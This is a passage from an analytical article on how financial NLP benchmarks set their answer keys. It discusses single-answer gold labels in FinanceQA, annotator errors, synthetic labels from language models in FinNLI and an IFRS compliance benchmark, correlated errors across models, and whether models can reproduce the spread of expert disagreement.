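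FinanceQA includes questions that nobody can answer without making an assumption. One asks for the value of Costco's variable lease assets, which the company doesn't report. The expected solution assumes that the ratio of assets to yearly costs is the same for variable leases as for operating leases, where Costco reports both. If operating leases cost 100 a year and have assets of 900, and variable leases cost 50 a year, the estimate is 450. Another analyst might value leases at eight times their yearly cost and get 400. FinanceQA gives credit only for exact matches, so the second analyst would presumably score zero, even if they explained their assumption clearly.

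The researchers report that they checked every answer by hand to make sure it was unambiguous. But the benchmark asks for an adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and accepts only one figure, even though they write that how to adjust it is "typically up to the analyst". All four models in the study got it wrong, which the researchers attribute to one or two missed adjustments.

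On the 46 questions that needed assumptions, each of the four models answered one or two correctly (2 to 4%). The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Mateega and colleagues conclude that models struggle with incomplete information. That may be true, but a model would also score low if it made sensible assumptions that differed from the answer key's.

They have a stronger case where the profession has a convention. Accounts payable days measure how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. If the company owes suppliers 80 at the start of the year and 120 at the end, and its goods cost 1,000 a year, the average balance gives 36.5 days and the year-end balance gives 43.8. The textbooks behind FinanceQA use the average, and an employer who compares many companies may reasonably insist on it. Naming the convention in the question would preserve the single answer without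 penalising models that learned another method.

### When one of the analysts is simply wrong

Many disagreements between financial annotators come from mistakes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) updated a benchmark of 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Most of the questions ask for information that the report states, such as revenue, cash flows or the company's legal form. Two annotators independently answered 46 of the benchmark's questions, and Spörer settled their disagreements by checking the reports. Annotators had missed some of a company's business segments, found only half of a table that ran over several pages, or mistaken one division's figures for the whole company's.

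Spörer also compared the annotators' answers with those of several models and reviewed every case where a model grader found a mismatch. As a result, 67 incomplete answers were corrected, along with 15 that contained claims the report didn't support. Other mistakes may remain, because the review couldn't catch those that the models had repeated. In an earlier study of the benchmark, human accuracy was 82.8%, although the annotators worked without time pressure and were told to double-check every answer.

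Adjudication suits errors like these because rereading the report shows which annotator was right, whereas soft labels would preserve the wrong figure.

Rereading didn't resolve every disagreement, even in this dataset. One question asked for a company's "key" financial figures, a term that Spörer acknowledges has no accepted definition. The updated version instead lists the required figures, such as net income and cash flow.

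Another question was about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The gold answer listed five areas for growth, including prestige beauty and plant-based foods, but the retrieved text also contained the company's three formal reporting segments. Only 2 of 20 models matched the gold answer. Spörer describes the other models' answers as plausible but incomplete, although an analyst asked for a company's segments could reasonably give the formal ones.

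## Synthetic labels with one right answer in financial benchmarks

In most of the financial benchmarks described so far, experts wrote or checked the answers, which is slow and expensive. Some builders instead use synthetic labels, which a language model produces. In one method, the builder chooses a label first and asks a model to write an example that fits it. In the other, several models label a real example, and the builder accepts the answer they agree on.

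Synthetic labels can hide disagreement among experts, whether a model writes a sentence to fit a label or labels a real sentence. If a dataset builder asks for a positive earnings-call statement, a model might well write the chief executive's sentence about margins and European orders. The label "positive" is set before anyone reads the sentence, so there are no votes to show that four in ten analysts would choose another label. If three models label the real sentence, the votes come from the models rather than from analysts. All three may choose "positive", and the dataset would then record a contested sentence as unanimous.

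### Examples written to fit a label

In *FinNLI*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used the first method to build a financial dataset for natural language inference, the same task as in VariErr NLI. The premises were real sentences from annual reports, US regulatory filings and earnings calls. For each premise, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B wrote a hypothesis that follows from it (entailment), one that conflicts with it (contradiction) and one that does neither (neutral). To vary the wording, they prompted the model with a role, such as financial reporter, and a writing style, such as social media.

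A filter then removed examples to make labels harder to predict from surface features, such as the word "might" in neutral hypotheses. The researchers also ran a general-purpose inference model on the examples. They improved the prompt using expert comments and the cases where the model's answer differed from the generated label. Three annotators with finance backgrounds labelled each of the 3,304 pairs in the test set, and their majority vote became the gold label.

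The annotators' majority label matched the generated label for 65% of GPT-4's first batch. After the researchers revised the prompt, it matched for 76% of the second batch. Llama's match rate rose from 65% to 77% in the same way. The match rate also varied a lot by class.

| Class | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 89% | 91% |
| Entailment | 54% | 75% |
| Neutral | 81% | 67% |

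Magomere and colleagues found that the models often added information to hypotheses that were supposed to follow from the premise. In one example, the premise is only that a company has identified several priorities for growth in 2007. The "entailed" hypothesis adds that its plan probably involves new investment and possibly restructuring, so the annotators changed the label to neutral. Added information explains the label changes better for Llama than for GPT-4. The researchers balanced the sample across the three classes, yet the annotators labelled 953 of GPT-4's 2,057 hypotheses as entailment, well over a third. They probably also changed many labels from neutral to entailment, as they did for a hypothesis that a company's cash flow had fluctuated, where the premise gave three very different yearly figures.

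### Model errors or differences of opinion?

The annotators agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. Given how common each label was, this means that all three chose the same label on roughly 88% of the pairs. Over the four batches, their majority rejected about 31% of the generated labels. Even if every pair that split the annotators was among the rejected ones, all three annotators must have contradicted the model in at least six of every ten rejections. Most of the mismatches were therefore model errors and not legitimate differences. (The paper also reports an overall match rate of 76.65%, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% average of its four batches.)

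The high kappa may understate how ambiguous the pairs are. Annotators had to choose one label but could mark their confidence as low. On 27% of pairs, they disagreed or at least one of them marked low confidence. Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 67% on those pairs, compared with 83% on the rest. The researchers reviewed 60 of its errors and judged 44% of them to be on ambiguous pairs.

The instructions also gave annotators answers to some debatable cases. In one example, the premise is that a company may acquire hotels in joint ventures that could lead to conflicts, and the hypothesis is that it is considering such partnerships. The instructions label this entailment, but an analyst could reasonably choose neutral, because companies routinely warn investors about things they "may" do without planning to do them. Annotators who learned the task from this example would tend to agree on similar sentences,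 even if they would have disagreed without it.

### How many training labels are wrong?

The experts labelled only the test set. Magomere and colleagues used the final prompt to generate 16,200 training pairs with Llama and kept the generated labels unchanged. The mismatch rate in the test set can't be applied directly to the training set, because the researchers deliberately included test pairs on which the general-purpose model disagreed with the generated label. Annotators changed 47% of those labels, but only 14% of the labels that the model agreed with.

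Based on their figures, experts would change roughly 21% of the training set's labels (0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 47%), or around 3,400. This assumes the general-purpose model agrees with about 80% of those labels, as it did with the generated labels after filtering. The 14% and 47% rates include earlier, worse prompts. If the final prompt lowered both in proportion, the estimate falls to about 16%, or 2,500 labels.

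These errors are probably systematic, which makes them more harmful than random ones. On the test, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 404 of the 995 neutral pairs as entailment, so it tends to treat plausible additions as logical consequences both when it writes hypotheses and when it judges them. A model trained on its labels could learn to do the same. Training on the generated labels still raised one model's F1 from 72.1% to 74.2%, but nobody compared this with training on expert-corrected labels.

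### Accepting what three models agree on

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the second method to build a benchmark for checking company accounts against International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that set out what companies must disclose. The researchers paired each of 4,000 paragraphs from mostly Canadian financial statements with the five rules whose text was most similar to it, giving 20,000 pairs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every pair as complied, not complied or not applicable.

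All three models gave the same answer for 11,161 pairs, and the benchmark uses that answer as the label. No person checked any of these labels. Akasukpe and colleagues disclose this and warn that a score on these pairs measures agreement with the models, not accuracy.

GPT-4.1's tendency to answer "not complied" is a reason to doubt the labels with that answer. On the pairs that divided the models, it answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time, while human analysts chose it for 15.8%. Even among pairs that most of the models labeled "not applicable", GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" for 47%. Its vote therefore adds little evidence to a unanimous "not complied", which in effect depends on the other two models. These 4,383 labels make up 39% of the unanimous set. A unanimous "not applicable" is better evidence because GPT-4.1 agreed despite its tendency to answer "not complied".

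The models could also agree because they all read the prompt the same way. Under the prompt, any missing disclosure counted as non-compliance, but the answer was "not applicable" if the rule was irrelevant to the passage. Suppose a paragraph gives a company's total lease debts, and the rule requires a schedule of when they fall due. One analyst might answer "not complied" because the schedule is missing. Another might answer "not applicable" because companies normally put the schedule in a different note. If all three models chose the first reading, the dataset would not record the second.

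Akasukpe and colleagues offer some evidence that the unanimous labels are useful. They trained a system to match rules with relevant paragraphs, using either 4,930 pairs labelled by the models or 1,616 labelled by people, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. But the training treated "complied" and "not complied" pairs alike, as examples of a rule matched with a relevant paragraph. The experiment therefore tests whether the models can identify relevant rules, not whether they can classify compliance correctly.

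### What an F1 of 81.7% means

Three junior analysts labelled the remaining pairs, on which the models had disagreed. Each took a separate share of about 3,000, so most pairs have one analyst's label. All three labelled the same 161 pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. They were unanimous on 81, split two to one on 75 and gave three different answers on 5. The majority label became the gold label for the two-to-one splits. Two senior specialists reviewed the contested pairs and settled three of the three-way splits. The researchers excluded the other two, which remained unresolved. The released labels contain one answer per pair.

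The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, using the models' answers and the text of each pair. Its weighted F1, which gives common labels more influence, was 81.7%. Gemini, the best single model, scored 71.3%, and a majority vote of the three models scored 67.1%. The Dawid-Skene model, which weights annotators by their estimated error rates, did no better than the vote.

The classifier is clearly better than the models it draws on, but its score of 81.7% is high partly because analysts labelled 73.9% of the pairs "not applicable". A system that always gave that answer would have a weighted F1 of about 63% and an accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 82.4% accuracy for the classifier. The classifier's F1 for "not complied", probably the label an auditor cares about most, is only about 50%.

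The score also depends on how often analysts agree with each other. On the 161 shared pairs, two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time. A system that always gave the panel's most common answer would match a randomly chosen panel member 82.4% of the time, which happens to equal the classifier's accuracy on the full set. The true limit for those pairs is probably lower, because panels of three exaggerate agreement. If analysts disagreed as often on the full set, the classifier would already be doing about as well as any system could.

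The full set is almost certainly less contested than the shared pairs, which include every case in which the three models gave three different answers. Those cases make up about 27% of the shared pairs but only 0.5% of the pairs sent to analysts. We don't know how much easier the other pairs are. The classifier is clearly worse than a second analyst if two analysts would agree on 90% of them, but better if they would agree on 75%. The researchers could have narrowed this down by having a second analyst label a random sample of ordinary pairs.

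It isn't clear how accurate the classifier is on the unanimous pairs either. It matches the models' labels on only 66% of them. The models may have mislabelled some of these pairs, but the classifier may also have made errors because it was trained only on pairs the models disagreed on. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the mismatches are due to each.

### Why models make the same mistakes

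Language models don't make errors independently, so three votes from them are weaker evidence than three independent votes would be. One likely reason their errors overlap is that companies train them on much of the same text. If most accounting textbooks and websites use a term loosely, every model trained on them may learn the loose meaning, and adding another such model would repeat the error instead of correcting it.

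*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much training data the models shared, so shared data remains a likely but unproven cause.

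Even a small overlap in errors greatly weakens a vote. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%.

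The usual advice is to combine models from different companies. In one set of Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, which used signals from inside the models instead of their written answers, doing so lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that drop would reduce shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate would reduce them to 4.2%. The measured reduction was also small, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and shared errors rose slightly with a second way of reading the signals. Using three companies' models for the IFRS labels was sensible but offers limited protection against shared errors.

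Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel on inference items from ChaosNLI. Nine models labelled 1,000 of them, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the nine models was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. Three models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1.7 votes. The nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

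All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) went against the human majority. People may have been nearly evenly split on some of the 29, so that the models' answer was a reasonable minority view. That is hardly better for a benchmark builder, because the models' unanimous vote would hide a real disagreement among people.

Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers from language models, with 50 to the same question in each run. In one group of results on difficult science questions, models were highly consistent 77% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different companies also made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

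### When consensus works

Agreement among models was very accurate in *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same three models as the IFRS benchmark. *FAITH* tests whether a system can recover a figure that the researchers have masked in a company's annual report. The correct answer is the figure the company published, so the models only label whether someone could work it out from the report's tables and surrounding text.

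To check this step, at least two financial experts judged 1,124 figures, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.905.

| Models' votes | Figures | Experts said it could be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| All three yes | 287 | 276 |
| Two yes, one no | 35 | 12 |
| One yes, two no | 175 | 11 |
| All three no | 627 | 1 |

The unanimous votes were right for 902 of 914 figures, or 98.7%. The main dataset keeps only figures that got three yes votes, and those votes were right 96% of the time in this check. If that rate holds, about 90 of its 2,406 figures can't be worked out, and a system that fails on them will be unfairly marked wrong.

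Consensus probably worked here because the question is narrow and has a definite answer. But expert agreement alone doesn't make synthetic labels reliable. FinNLI's annotators agreed almost as closely, and its generated labels were still often wrong. Judging an existing text may be easier for a model than writing one that fits a label exactly, and one of FinNLI's two generators was an older model. Unlike the IFRS benchmark, *FAITH* measured how often unanimous votes were right before relying on them.

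They also acknowledge that the filter may remove the hardest cases. It would have dropped 24 of the 300 figures that the experts thought could be worked out. Figures that need three or more inputs or several steps made up 2.7% of those 300 but about 0.4% of the main dataset. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because experts classified the first group and models classified the second.

### Can models reproduce the spread of expert opinion?

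A benchmark builder could avoid relying on a single right answer by asking a model to predict how experts would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They asked models of different sizes what share of annotators would give a positive label, then compared the predictions with the actual shares.

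The models did badly on the most contested items, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Always answering 50% would give an error of at most 17 percentage points on any of these items, but the models' errors, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 19 to 29 points across the datasets and prompts. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told that every item was contested, but recognising contested items is much of what a builder would need them for.

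Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse on these items than similar models without that training, winning 18% of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two such models differed and found that the model with that training usually assumed all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking a model directly for the share worked better than drawing ten answers and counting them, although counting was better at finding the majority label. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large model on four of the five sets of contested items. The large models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

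Other studies also find a weak link between model uncertainty and human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread of a model's scores with the spread of human ratings. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that models don't capture uncertainty about emotions, and proposes calibration as a remedy. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

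Models can also show too much doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with three human annotators on questions that have two possible answers and an "unknown" option. For most models, the most common mismatch was choosing "unknown" where a person had chosen one of the two answers. "Unknown" doesn't represent a divided panel well either, because experts who firmly disagree are not undecided.

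The strongest evidence in the models' favour is about which items are contested rather than how opinion divides on them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science studies, and finds that the models disagreed more on texts that also divided the students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the students, and between the students and the more capable models. A benchmark builder can therefore use disagreement among models to find doubtful items or badly written rules. Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that an item is clear, because the models may share the same reading.

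### Generating more than one interpretation

A builder could ask a model to list every label an expert might defend, and the assumption behind each, instead of asking for one example per label. For the hotel sentence, the model might give "entailment, if 'may acquire' means the company is considering it" and "neutral, if this is a standard warning to investors". Several experts would then mark the interpretations they accept and add any the model missed. The share of experts accepting each label could serve as the answer key.

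This resembles the method that produced VariErr NLI, where annotators judged one another's explanations, except that here a model writes the explanations. Ni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues on whether models can approximate the spread of human labels from a few explanations. None of the three financial benchmarks used a method like the one proposed here. The main risk is that a model can write a convincing defence of a bad label, so experts would have to reject interpretations as well as approve them. They should also label some items before seeing the model's list, to show whether the list influences them.

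For existing datasets, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes having human reviewers check items on which the models disagree, and reporting results as a range where doubt remains. In the simplest version, suppose three models agree that 300 of 1,000 company statements are optimistic, agree that 600 are not, and split on the other 100. The share of optimistic statements is then between 30% and 40%. This range is too narrow if experts would also dispute some of the 900 statements on which the models agree.

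Only people can check for that, but they don't need to review every pair. Three analysts could label a random 300 of the 11,161 unanimous IFRS pairs. If about 10% of the existing labels were wrong, the sample would give the error rate to within roughly three percentage points. The analysts' votes would also show how often people disagree on the "unanimous" pairs. This would take 900 judgments, about a tenth of the number analysts made for the rest of the benchmark.
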